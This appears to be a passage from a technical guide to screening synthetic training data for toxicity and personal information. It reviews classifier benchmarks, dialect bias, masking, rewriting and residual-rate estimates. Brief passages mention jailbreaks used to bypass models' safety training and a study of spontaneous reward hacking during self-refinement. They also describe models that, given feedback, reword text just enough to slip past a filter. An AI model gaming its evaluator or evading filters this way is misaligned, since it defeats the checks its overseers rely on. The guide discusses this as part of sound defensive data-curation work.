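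Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective, but it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. It was also trained on Jigsaw's labels, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Unitary warns that the copies of Detoxify on Hugging Face give different results from its own software library, so the name alone doesn't fully identify the model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and tells developers that they may need to adjust their thresholds. Its 2026 document describes a version dated September 2024, and recording that version's name is more useful than recording "latest".

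A threshold chosen for Perspective won't necessarily work with any of these tools, since a score of 0.7 can mean something different in each. Developers who want to keep the same standard can label a few hundred of their own texts by hand, score them with both Perspective and the new tool while Perspective is still running, and choose the new threshold that gives similar recall.

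## What toxicity classifiers miss and what they wrongly remove

Toxicity classifiers find most slurs and crude insults. They often miss hostility in polite language, and they wrongly flag harmless text that contains a swear word or the name of a minority group. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors occur because classifiers judge a message by its words instead of by what it does.

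### Hostility without insults

This invented sentence contains no slur or threat, but it implies that newcomers should leave: "A town should look after its own first, and since the newcomers came, nobody can get a doctor's appointment."

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested whether detectors flag arguments like this. They started from hateful posts in existing collections and used language models to work backwards from each post's conclusion to a widely shared value and a claim about the group. Only the value and the claim appear in the new text. A second version refers to the group in code, and a third adds disclaimers and insinuation in the style of a social media post. The benchmark has 4,745 cases in each version. The table shows the share that each detector flagged:

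| | Original post | Polite argument | Coded group name | With disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hate speech classifiers, average | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B, prompted | 94.8% | 64.6% | 40.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Average of all 12 detectors | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

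These miss rates are probably higher than a developer would see in practice, because the team kept only arguments that had already passed a safety filter. Some of the texts may also not deserve a flag. When three people checked 500 cases, at least two of them could infer the hostile view in 85% of the polite arguments but only 64% of the versions with disclaimers. A detector that always agreed with the majority would therefore score about 64% in the last column.

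The benchmark contains no harmless texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This makes GPT-5 mini's 70% score hard to judge. Detectors did worst on politics and social class, where hostile arguments look most like ordinary debate. A filter strict enough to catch those arguments might also delete a lot of legitimate opinion.

Detection results are much better on ToxiGen, an older benchmark of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements that GPT-3 wrote about demographic groups. Most of the toxic statements imply their hostility rather than state it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B missed none of the toxic statements tested and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The smaller Llama 3.2 model in the table above missed 9.5% of the toxic statements, compared with 35% of the polite arguments in SoftHateBench and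 70% of those with disclaimers.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators agreed only moderately on which ToxiGen statements were harmful, so Llama 3.1's almost perfect match with the labels looks too good. ToxiGen has been public since 2022, and the Llama models may have learned from it. A high score on ToxiGen is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch implied hostility in a new dataset.

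### Replies that are harmful only in context

Some messages are harmless from one person and alarming from another. In an example from Sabadin and colleagues, "don't tell your mum about our chats" might come from an older sibling planning a surprise present, but from an unknown adult to a 13-year-old it is a warning sign of grooming. A classifier that scores only the message must give both the same score. The researchers know of no public dataset that pairs harmless and harmful uses of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams, so nobody can yet say how often classifiers miss the harmful ones.

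*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, presented in June 2026) tested Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service on two sets of conversations. The "offensive" set had 12,000 exchanges with insults, threats, profanity or hate speech. The "specialized" set had 2,200 exchanges in which the reply agreed with something abusive, expressed a biased opinion, or ignored signs that the other person was in distress. For example, "Cool, enjoy your weekend" contains no rude words, but it is a harmful reply to someone who writes that they can't see a way out. The team added an equal number of harmless exchanges to each set.

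| | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive set** | | |
| Precision | 99% | 99% |
| Recall | 52% | 55% |
| F1 | 68% | 71% |
| **Specialized set** | | |
| Precision | 100% | 99% |
| Recall | 56% | 64% |
| F1 | 72% | 78% |
| Recall, replies that agree with abuse | 84% | 70% |
| Recall, biased opinions | 51% | 84% |
| Recall, replies that ignore distress | 20% | 37% |
| **Average F1 over both sets** | **70%** | **74.5%** |

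The average F1 scores of 70% and 74.5% reflect almost perfect precision but poor recall. Even in the offensive set, both services missed nearly half of the toxic exchanges. Perspective's 84% for agreement with abuse may overstate how well it detects such replies. If the team scored each reply together with the message before it, Perspective could have flagged the abusive message rather than the reply.

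The precision figures are too optimistic for most datasets. The harmless exchanges came from PersonaChat, in which crowd workers make small talk as invented characters, and few of those would confuse a classifier. Toxic examples also made up half of each test set, which raises precision. Cheruvu and colleagues used an older OpenAI model and a threshold of 0.5 for Perspective, so a newer model or a lower threshold might have caught more toxic text.

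The team's own method did better, with an average F1 of 90.3%. It asks Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained model from 2023, whether it is safe to continue the conversation. But this advantage depends on how common toxicity is. The next table applies the error rates from the offensive set to 10,000 exchanges of which only 100 are toxic:

| | Toxic exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
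| Perspective | 52 | 39 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 86 | 203 | 0.44 |

Perspective now has the higher F1 because Llama 2 Chat flags five times as many harmless exchanges. A developer who can easily replace deleted samples would still be right to choose Llama 2 Chat, which misses 14 toxic exchanges compared with Perspective's 48. Other models may err in the opposite direction. Kath and colleagues describe research in which Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 labeled too much text as abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labeled too little.

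### Dangerous advice in a friendly tone

Toxicity classifiers aren't designed to check whether advice is true, so lowering their threshold wouldn't help them catch dangerous advice that sounds kind. For example, a classifier could pass "A spoonful of honey is a gentle cough remedy for a three-month-old," even though honey can give babies botulism.

Cheruvu and colleagues left out the harmful medical advice category of DiaSafety, one of the collections they used, because they considered it too narrow. The closest available figures are their results for replies that ignore distress, which suggest that general classifiers are bad at finding harm in polite text. Developers who generate health, legal or financial text need to check the facts separately.

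### One bad passage in a long document

A filter can also miss an obvious insult that falls beyond its length limit. The samples in GigaVerbo-v2 Synth, the Portuguese collection, average about 830 tokens, or very roughly 3,300 characters. If a sample that long contained one insult at a random point, Perspective, with its 501-character limit, would have had about a 15% chance of processing it. A model limited to 512 tokens would have about a 62% chance.

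Developers can raise these upper limits on recall by splitting the text, but not by changing the threshold. Most benchmarks can't reveal this problem because their texts are short. The samples in HateBench, the main test on model-written hate speech, average 66 words.

### Languages with little training data

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two recent multilingual safety models. They used pairs of similarly worded sentences, only one of which was hateful. For each language, they estimated how often each system gave the hateful sentence a higher score than the harmless one (guessing would be right half the time) and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers.

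The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved. The test is deliberately hard because similar wording removes the clues that help classifiers most. Classifiers should make fewer errors on ordinary text.

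Measuring only false positives can hide this kind of failure. A classifier that barely works in a language may flag almost nothing in it, which keeps the false positive rate very low but leaves speakers of that language unprotected. Developers of multilingual datasets need to measure recall in every language they publish.

### Do the classifiers work on model-written text?

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers trained on human comments also work on text from language models. The researchers gave six models simple requests, such as to say something positive or something toxic about a group, for 34 groups defined by traits such as religion, ethnicity, sexuality and disability. They sent each request three times on its own and three times with each of two jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts.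 At least two of the researchers labelled each text, and they judged 3,641 to be hateful.

The team then ran eight detectors. The table shows F1 scores for four of them, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. The last column shows scores on a separate set of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | All six models | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.821 | 0.679 |
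| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.632 |
| Detoxify, original version | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.782 | 0.595 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.742 |

All eight detectors did better on model-written text overall than on human comments, but most did much worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models.

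Perspective, by contrast, mostly erred by flagging harmless text. It classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts correctly, so filtering with it would have deleted the other 54%. Given that error rate and the number of texts in each class, its reported F1 of 0.621 is possible only if it caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts.

Swearing probably explains many of the false positives. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, often to strengthen a compliment, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. The jailbreaks encouraged this style, so a developer who uses GPT-4 to generate customer emails should see far fewer false positives.

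*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with nine models, three of them new. The team collected 10,953 texts that were not refusals and had GPT-5 mini label them. Perspective had an F1 of 0.835, and OpenAI's current moderation model had 0.891. Both figures are somewhat generous because the team chose each detector's threshold to give the highest F1 on the data, and OpenAI made both the labelling model and the top-scoring detector. In a check of 900 texts, people agreed with GPT-5 mini's labels 88% of the time.

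The replication gives little information about how often detectors miss hate speech from newer models, because most of those models wouldn't write any. Even with the jailbreaks, GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS and the current version of GPT-4 produced no hateful texts, while Mistral 7B produced 1,253. Becker and colleagues write that detectors still do worse on text from models such as GPT-5, but they could measure only false positives for GPT-5 nano because none of its texts were hateful.

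A well-guarded model asked to write ordinary text will rarely produce open hate speech, so much of what a classifier flags in its output is likely to be harmless. Any harmful text that remains is more likely to be the politely worded kind that classifiers miss.

### A narrower vocabulary of insults

Classifiers may do better on model-written hate speech partly because models use fewer different insults. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, altered several Llama, Qwen and Cogito models so that they would not refuse, and had them rewrite neutral or negative sentences as toxic ones. The ten resulting datasets each contained between 293 and 386 different insults, compared with 390 in a comparable human-written dataset.

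Some models also relied heavily on one swear word. Qwen3 32B used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Llama 3 8B did this less, and its most common swear word made up about the same share of its top five as in the human data.

Pletenev and colleagues then trained models to remove toxicity from human-written sentences. The model trained on human examples left 34 different insults in its output, and those trained on model-written examples left 36 to 49. The same problem could affect classifiers, though the study didn't test them. A classifier that recognizes a few common swear words can catch a lot of model-written abuse and still miss rarer insults in human comments. This would fit the HateBench results, though the human comments there also differed in source and labelling.

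A classifier that does well on human comments may still misclassify generated text, such as GPT-4's profane compliments. Developers who screen both human seed documents and generated text should therefore measure recall and false positives separately for each. People can also reword hateful text to evade a classifier, which a model generating a dataset doesn't normally do.

### Harmless text that classifiers flag

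HateCheck, a 2021 set of short test sentences, provides the clearest evidence of wrongful flagging. It includes harmless uses of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Sabadin and colleagues report that the four models in the original study classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, and that two commercial services did worst. The same models were almost perfect on harmless sentences that used a swear word for emphasis.

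That seems to conflict with the HateBench result, where Perspective flagged many of GPT-4's profane compliments. The difference may be that every text in HateBench is about a group of people. Classifiers may have learned to accept a swear word added to "a great idea" but not one next to the word "gay" or "Muslim".

Becker and colleagues found many false positives of this kind for gay people, including a text that begins "Gay people are awesome". The errors largely disappeared when they went back to the original study's results, so they blame their own choice of thresholds. A threshold that gives the best F1 for a whole dataset can therefore work badly for a particular group.

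*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) shows the same effect with two sentences scored by toxic-bert, an early Detoxify model. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. A filter set at 0.7, a common starting threshold, would keep the first and delete the second. This is only one pair, but the method is useful because the sentences differ in a single word. A developer can write a few dozen such pairs in an afternoon and run them before choosing a threshold.

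Health terms and quoted abuse may cause similar errors, although there is less evidence that they do. Shen and colleagues replaced one word at a time to find which words changed a detector's score most. "Gay" had the largest effect on all three detectors they examined, and "impaired" ranked tenth for OpenAI's. All the texts were about groups that such words describe, so the result shows that the words affect the score but not that they cause false positives. A sentence that quotes abuse, such as "My neighbour called me an idiot, so I stopped visiting", contains the same insult as an attack. A dataset of conversations that support victims of bullying would contain many such sentences.

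### Dialect

Classifiers tend to score African American English, which has its own grammar (as in "She at the library studying"), as more toxic than standard American English. Sabadin and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. Part of the bias came from the annotators, who called fewer of the tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect the writer was probably using.

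Ghimire looked for the same bias in toxic-bert, using 10,000 tweets in each dialect:

| Average score | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |

The averages overstate what a typical writer would experience. The median toxicity score for African American English was only about 0.05, so most of these tweets scored very low on toxic-bert and a minority scored much higher. Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and some surely weren't. Another model had sorted the tweets by dialect, possibly using slang or swearing to do so. The study is good evidence that a single threshold removes more text in one dialect than in the other, but it can't show how much of the removed text was harmless.

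### How strict should a filter be?

The case for strict filtering is stronger for generated data than for web text, because a model can easily replace what the filter deletes. A developer could accept many false positives if they were spread evenly over all kinds of text.

Wrongful removals disproportionately affect text by and about minorities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a web-text dataset whose creators had deleted every page containing a banned word. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English typical of Hispanic Americans, but only 6% of those in English typical of white Americans. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that models trained on text filtered by Perspective scores handled minority dialects and texts about minorities less well.

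If African American English made up 10% of a dataset, removal rates like these (42% for it and 6% for the rest) would cut its share to 6.4%. A word list is cruder than a classifier, so a modern filter probably removes less African American English. Generating replacements doesn't automatically restore the balance, because the new texts have to pass the same filter. Those that pass are likely to be the blandest, without in-group humour, reclaimed words or accounts of abuse.

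A lower threshold catches more insults, but many polite arguments against a group would still pass, as would the advice about honey. Beyond some point, the filter mostly removes harmless text that contains rude words or group names.

How much wrongful removal matters depends on the dataset. A collection of generated maths problems loses almost nothing from a very strict filter. Dialogues meant to represent how people talk can lose a lot, so a moderate threshold with human review of borderline cases is better for them. Raising the threshold only for the dialect most often wrongly flagged would keep more of its harmless text, but Sabadin and colleagues warn that this also weakens protection for its speakers, who may be the targets of the abuse that then gets through. Before changing a threshold for one group, a developer should compare both error rates on hand-labelled texts by and about that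 group.

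## Discarding, masking, rewriting or regenerating flagged samples

When a filter flags a sample, a developer can discard it, mask the part that caused the flag, have a language model rewrite it, or generate a new sample from the same prompt. The table shows what each action might do to an invented complaint: "I'm Maria Lopez, maria.lopez@example.org, and I want my refund, you idiots."

| Action | Result | Main side effect |
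|---|---|---|
| Discard | Nothing | Samples of this kind become rarer |
| Mask with placeholders | "I'm [PERSON], [EMAIL], and I want my refund, you idiots." | The text no longer reads naturally |
| Mask with fakes (pseudonymise) | "I'm Anna Keller, anna.keller@example.net, and I want my refund, you idiots." | A fake can match a real person |
| Rewrite | "I would like a refund, please." | The meaning or tone can change |
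| Regenerate | A different complaint | The new sample can be bad too |

Masking works better for personal identifiers than for abuse. Deleting "you idiots" would fix an otherwise civil complaint, but a polite argument against a group has no single offensive word to delete.

Masking also needs a better detector than discarding does, because the detector has to find every identifier in a sample rather than just one. Suppose a detector finds each identifier 90% of the time, and a sample has three. If the misses are independent, discarding fails 0.1% of the time, because the detector has to miss all three, while masking leaves at least one identifier 27% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because a detector that can't handle a text's language or layout may miss everything in it. It is still a good reason to discard samples with many identifiers, as *Dolma* does with web pages that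 have six or more.

When the detector misses personal information, replacing the rest with realistic fakes hides it better than using placeholders. A missed name stands out if all the others read [PERSON], but readers can't easily tell it apart from realistic fakes. The dataset's reviewers can't either, so they should check a copy with placeholders before a script inserts the fakes.

### CuratorKIT's rules

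CuratorKIT, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' library, rejects texts that contain credentials and replaces personal information with fakes before it checks for toxicity. For that last check, it scores the text with Detoxify in six categories and acts on the highest score:

| Highest Detoxify score | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Accept |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Send to a language-model judge, if the developer has set one up |
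| Above 0.5 | Reject |

The judge reviews only texts with intermediate Detoxify scores, so it can't correct Detoxify's mistakes on texts that score low or high. For example, a polite argument against a group passes without review if it scores 0.05, and a profane compliment goes straight to the rejection file if it scores 0.7. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal and social science texts, which often discuss sensitive subjects. This reduces the judge's workload but lets more texts pass without review.

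The library uses fake values because placeholders disrupt the text and lead to worse questions and answers. It keeps a list of replacements for each text and starts a new list for the next one, so nobody can use a fake name to link two texts about the same person. The list matches only exact strings, so "Maria Lopez" and "Ms Lopez" would probably get unrelated fake names and appear to be two people.

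Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested these checks on 184 samples that a model had written for the purpose. Some contained keys, some contained personal information, some were hostile, and one batch was clean. The credentials check rejected all 184, including the clean ones, though the team presents this as confirmation that the least resource-intensive check stops contamination early. Because no sample got past it, the test did not measure how well the other two checks work.

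The cause may be the limits for random-looking strings. The team advises raising them for ordinary prose, but the suggested values are too high. For hexadecimal strings, the new limit is 4.5 bits of entropy per character. These strings use only 22 different characters, counting capital and small letters separately, so their entropy can't exceed about 4.46 bits and the test would never flag them. For Base64, a common format for keys, the new limit is 5.5 bits. A string needs at least 46 different characters to exceed that, so the test would miss every key shorter than 46 characters. The patterns for known key formats would still work.

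All three checks run before generation, which keeps credentials away from the company whose model writes the samples, but the output still needs its own screening. According to Lexsi Labs' *CuratorKIT*, the library's package page, the checks after generation cover faithfulness to the source, quality and near-duplicates, but not personal information or toxicity. Developers can screen for these by running the finished dataset through the first three checks with generation switched off, much as the team did with its 184 samples.

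### How much bad text gets through

The residual rate is the share of released samples that are still bad after filtering. If the developer discards every flagged sample, this rate depends on the prevalence *p* (the share of samples that were bad before filtering), the recall *r*, and the false positive rate *f* (the share of harmless samples that the filter flags).

Take a million samples with *p* = 1%, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 2%. Of the 10,000 bad samples, the filter misses 10%, or 1,000. Of the 990,000 harmless ones, it passes 98%, or 970,200. The released dataset therefore has 971,200 samples, of which 1,000 are bad. In general:

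```
residual rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]
```

Here the rate is about 0.10%, or some 1,030 bad samples in every million released. The next table gives the number per million for other values, with *f* still at 2%:

| Prevalence | Recall 50% | Recall 90% | Recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 510 | 102 | 10 |
| 1% | 5,127 | 1,030 | 103 |
| 5% | 26,151 | 5,342 | 537 |

When bad samples are rare, halving their prevalence reduces the residual rate about as much as halving the share that the filter misses. A better prompt or a cleaner set of seed documents can therefore lower the rate as much as a better detector. False positives raise the rate slightly. If the false positive rate *f* rose from 2% to 20%, the filter would delete many more harmless samples but miss the same 1,000 bad ones, so the residual rate would rise from 1,030 to 1,261 per million.

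The formula changes if the developer masks or rewrites flagged samples, because they stay in the dataset. Let *q* be the share of flagged bad samples that are still bad after the repair. If the repair does not spoil any harmless samples, then:

```
residual rate = p(1 − r) + prq
```

In the earlier example, repair leaves 1,000 bad samples per million if it always works, almost the same as discarding, and 1,900 if it fails 10% of the time. A publisher who knows the detector's recall but hasn't checked the repaired samples could therefore underestimate the residual rate by nearly half.

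### Discard or try again?

Regenerating flagged samples keeps a sample for every prompt, but it can leave a larger share of bad text than discarding them, because some prompts are riskier than others. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts. Half never produce bad text, and the other half produce it 50% of the time. The filter has a recall of 0.9 and no false positives.

On each attempt at a risky prompt, the model has a 50% chance of writing a good sample, a 5% chance of writing a bad one that the filter misses, and a 45% chance of writing one that the filter catches. One in eleven of the samples that pass is therefore bad, whichever method the developer uses. The methods differ in how many samples from risky prompts they release:

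| | From safe prompts | From risky prompts | Bad samples | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 500 | 275 | 25 | 3.2% |
| Regenerate until one passes | 500 | 500 | 45 | 4.5% |

Discarding flagged samples also removes some of the risky prompts, while regeneration keeps all of those prompts. If the developer needs exactly 1,000 samples and replaces the discarded ones by drawing new prompts from the same mixture, the rate stays at 3.2%.

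A flag is also evidence that the prompt tends to produce bad samples, so the developer could generate two samples for each prompt and release one of them only if both pass. In this example, that would reduce the share of bad samples to 2.1%, but it would require twice as many model calls and leave only about 650 samples.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* describes an experiment that shows both the benefit of regeneration and the problem with risky prompts. A model continued sentence openings, with up to four attempts for each continuation. It stopped when a toxicity classifier gave a score below 0.01, and if no attempt passed, the system kept the one with the lowest score. The researchers then used Perspective, a different classifier, to measure how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic:

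| | Without retries | With up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless openings | 44% | 5% |
| Toxic openings | 87% | 31% |

Retrying helped a great deal, but toxic openings remained about six times as likely to produce toxic text. Some of the remaining 31% were probably false positives, since human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained after strong filtering. Keeping the lowest-scoring output is also riskier for a dataset than for a chatbot, because a chatbot has to answer something, while a dataset developer can leave a prompt out after four failures.

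The main argument for regeneration is that discarding removes unusual samples. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, gave language models lists of facts, such as a patient's condition and test results, and asked for a text consistent with all of them. Some lists were typical and others described rare combinations. Software checked each text and told the model which facts it had got wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of lists that led to an accepted text was:

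| | Typical lists | Unusual lists |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 82% | 18% |
| Up to ten attempts, with feedback | 99% | 88% |

The overall success rates imply that about a quarter of the lists were unusual. Discarding every failed first attempt would have reduced the unusual lists' share of the dataset to about 7%, while allowing ten attempts kept it at about 23%. Discarding flagged samples could similarly reduce the share of generated conversations with victims of bullying, which a toxicity filter may flag for quoting abuse.

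The better method depends on why some prompts fail more often. If those prompts tend to produce harmful text, the developer should drop or rewrite them. If they produce harmless text that the filter misjudges, regeneration or human review is better. The number of attempts per prompt doesn't show the cause, so someone has to read some of the rejected samples.

### Telling the model why it failed

To regenerate a flagged sample, developers can repeat the original prompt or add an explanation of what was wrong. With an explanation, the model may fix the problem or only change the text enough to pass the filter. For example, if told that its text contained an email address, the model could leave the address out, or it could write "maria dot lopez at example dot org", which a regex would miss.

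Feedback can therefore increase the share of bad samples even if the model writes fewer of them. In the example with 1,000 prompts, suppose feedback halves the chance of bad text from a risky prompt to 25%, but the filter catches only half of the bad text that the model writes after feedback. After regeneration, 5.7% of samples would then be bad instead of 4.5%.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) saw something similar with essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays in five rounds, with a second copy of GPT-3.5 scoring each version and suggesting improvements. People then rated the essays using the same criteria. The second copy's scores rose and stayed high, but the human ratings fell in the last round.

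A third copy of GPT-3.5, which was given one essay at a time without the earlier versions or comments, produced scores close to the human ratings. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. The problem was milder with GPT-4, whose essays people rated more highly in the later rounds. Current models may do better, but a final check by a model that hasn't been given the feedback is an easy precaution.

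Essay quality is more subjective than the presence of a phone number, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about PII filters. Pan and colleagues describe more relevant research, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. A developer who improves samples for one purpose should therefore run all the other filters again.

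Repeating the prompt without feedback to replace a flagged sample doesn't teach the model to evade the filter, but it still selects for whatever the filter misses. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that choosing among a model's outputs can exploit an evaluator's mistakes without any training.

In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people found a factual error in 1.8% of the texts that the software accepted at its default threshold. A looser threshold raised this to 8.2%, and the strictest one lowered it to 0.8%. But the strictest threshold also rejected more correct texts, and the forced rewrites introduced new errors. The share of facts that the dataset stated correctly fell from 99.1% to 94.3%. When a filter triggers rewriting, its false positives can damage good samples as well as waste them.

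Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, compared discarding, plain retries and a more elaborate repair method. They generated questions and answers from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia, and planted faults in about 20% of them. One check compared each answer with its source, and another scored its quality. The repair method tried lower randomness, a stricter prompt or a new question for answers that didn't match their source. For low-quality answers, it passed on the judge's criticism and asked for a better version. With the largest generator, the results were:

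| | Samples accepted | Planted faults rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Discard failures | 58% | |
| Up to five plain retries | 72% | 49% |
| Diagnose and repair | 88.5% | 89% |

The repair method accepted far more samples, but the 89% can't be the share of planted faults it finally rejected. Rejecting that many would mean rejecting about 18% of all samples, and the method rejected only 11.5%. The figure probably counts every sample that failed the first check, including those the method later repaired and accepted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repair saves samples, but it doesn't show that repair lets fewer faults through than retrying.

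Of the answers that the method repaired to match their source, 45% to 51% then failed the quality check. Similarly, a rewrite that removes an insult could introduce a name, so a repaired sample should go through every check again, starting with the first filter.

### Google DeepMind's Generative Data Refinement

A more ambitious approach is to have a language model rewrite every text in a dataset, without first using a separate detector. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, call this GDR. They prompt the model to replace personal information with obvious fakes of the same length, such as "12345", and to leave everything else unchanged.

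They tested it on more than 20,000 sentences with 108 categories of PII, including driving licence numbers and access keys. A script generated each identifier in the correct format, with a valid checksum where one exists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the sentences around them. For most numeric identifiers, the test also used the same digits in a harmless sentence. For example, 130596315 was a passport number in one sentence and a quantity of water on Mars in another. The team compared GDR, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a commercial service that combines patterns and trained detectors:

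| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial detector | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GDR | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Because the test paired personal and harmless uses of each number, GDR's precision of 0.80 means that it changed roughly a quarter of the harmless numbers. The commercial detector flagged about half of the personal numbers and half of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. The test was unusually hard for a detector that depends on format and nearby keywords, since half of the sentences with PII didn't name the type of identifier. It may also have favoured GDR, because the same model wrote and cleaned the sentences.

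Smaller models had similar recall but much lower precision. Examples in the prompt helped, but if all of them contained PII, the models changed more harmless numbers. Making half of the examples harmless fixed this. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, a small model, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro after training on 10,000 sentences like those in the test. Some of that gain may come from learning the style of the test sentences.

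A rewriting model can also follow a rule that a list of PII types can't express. Jiang and colleagues generated 10,000 company profiles, each containing the public name of the current chief executive and the secret name of a future one. The commercial service removed both names, and a model trained on its output couldn't answer questions about either. GDR replaced only the secret names. A model trained on that version never revealed a secret name, and it correctly named the current chief executive or the company 25% of the time, compared with 32% for a model trained on the original profiles.

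The team then used GDR on 1.2 million lines of code from 479 open-source projects that experts had labelled. It agreed with the experts on individual lines far more often than the commercial service did. Its mistakes were of several kinds:

- It replaced placeholders that were already safe with new ones.
- It replaced the names of variables. In one line that processes a password, it changed the variable `upass` to `abcdef`, which would probably stop the program from working.
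- It left some long strings, such as revision numbers and hashes, that the experts had marked as PII.

Some of GDR's apparent mistakes were correct. It found private web addresses and keys that the experts had overlooked, and it left alone harmless defaults that they had marked, such as test@example.com. But agreement with the experts doesn't always mean a change was useful. One rewrite that was counted as correct replaced a software library's public key token, which isn't secret and which a program may need to find the right library. Developers who rewrite code should run its tests afterwards.

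### Turning abuse into polite text

Jiang and colleagues also used GDR on 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racist and sexist abuse. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals, while the conversations written from scratch shared about three times as many two-word phrases with each other. Rewriting real text can therefore avoid the sameness common in generated datasets.

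A lower toxicity score doesn't mean that a rewrite is accurate or harmless. In one published example, the writer accuses another user of wanting "to be swarmed by foreigners". The rewrite says that the other user is concerned about immigration, which is nearly the opposite. In the reply, a contrast between earlier European immigrants and "fake refugees" becomes a calm statement that the current refugee situation is different. This removes the insult but keeps part of the hostile argument in a polite form that toxicity classifiers often miss.

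In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make rewriting more reliable. They trained a small model on hate speech and compared its predictions with those of the rewriting model at each word. When a word was much more likely under the hate speech model, they lowered its probability in the rewriting model. They then generated several rewrites and kept the one that best combined a low Detoxify score with a meaning close to the original.

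To test the result, they trained the older model GPT2-XL on the rewritten text and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic:

| Training text | Toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 54% |
| Rewritten with a prompt alone | 48% |
| Rewritten with toxic words suppressed | 26% |
| Same, with the best of three rewrites | 28% |

Also using several levels of randomness brought the figure down to 18%. Detoxify helped choose the rewrites and also measured the result, which would normally make such figures suspect, but most of the improvement came from suppressing toxic words, a step that doesn't use Detoxify. Without systematic human ratings, it's unclear how much polite hostility remained.

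Shao and colleagues report that stronger detoxification can make text more formulaic and weaken sarcasm and emotion. GPT2-XL's output also became much less varied after training on the rewritten text, with its score for distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.46 to 0.22.

Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that GDR needs up to about a third as much as a full training run on the same data. A smaller model would reduce this, and later training runs can reuse the rewritten data. The extra computation can be worthwhile for real text with knowledge that exists nowhere else, which GDR was designed to save. A generated complaint about a refund contains no such knowledge. For most generated datasets, it makes more sense to rewrite the seed documents if they need it, discard bad outputs, and generate replacements from new prompts.

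## Estimating how much passed the filters

Developers rarely know a filter's recall on their own data, so they have to estimate it before using the residual-rate formula, or look for bad samples among those that passed. Many papers do neither and report only what the filter found.

### A scan that found nothing

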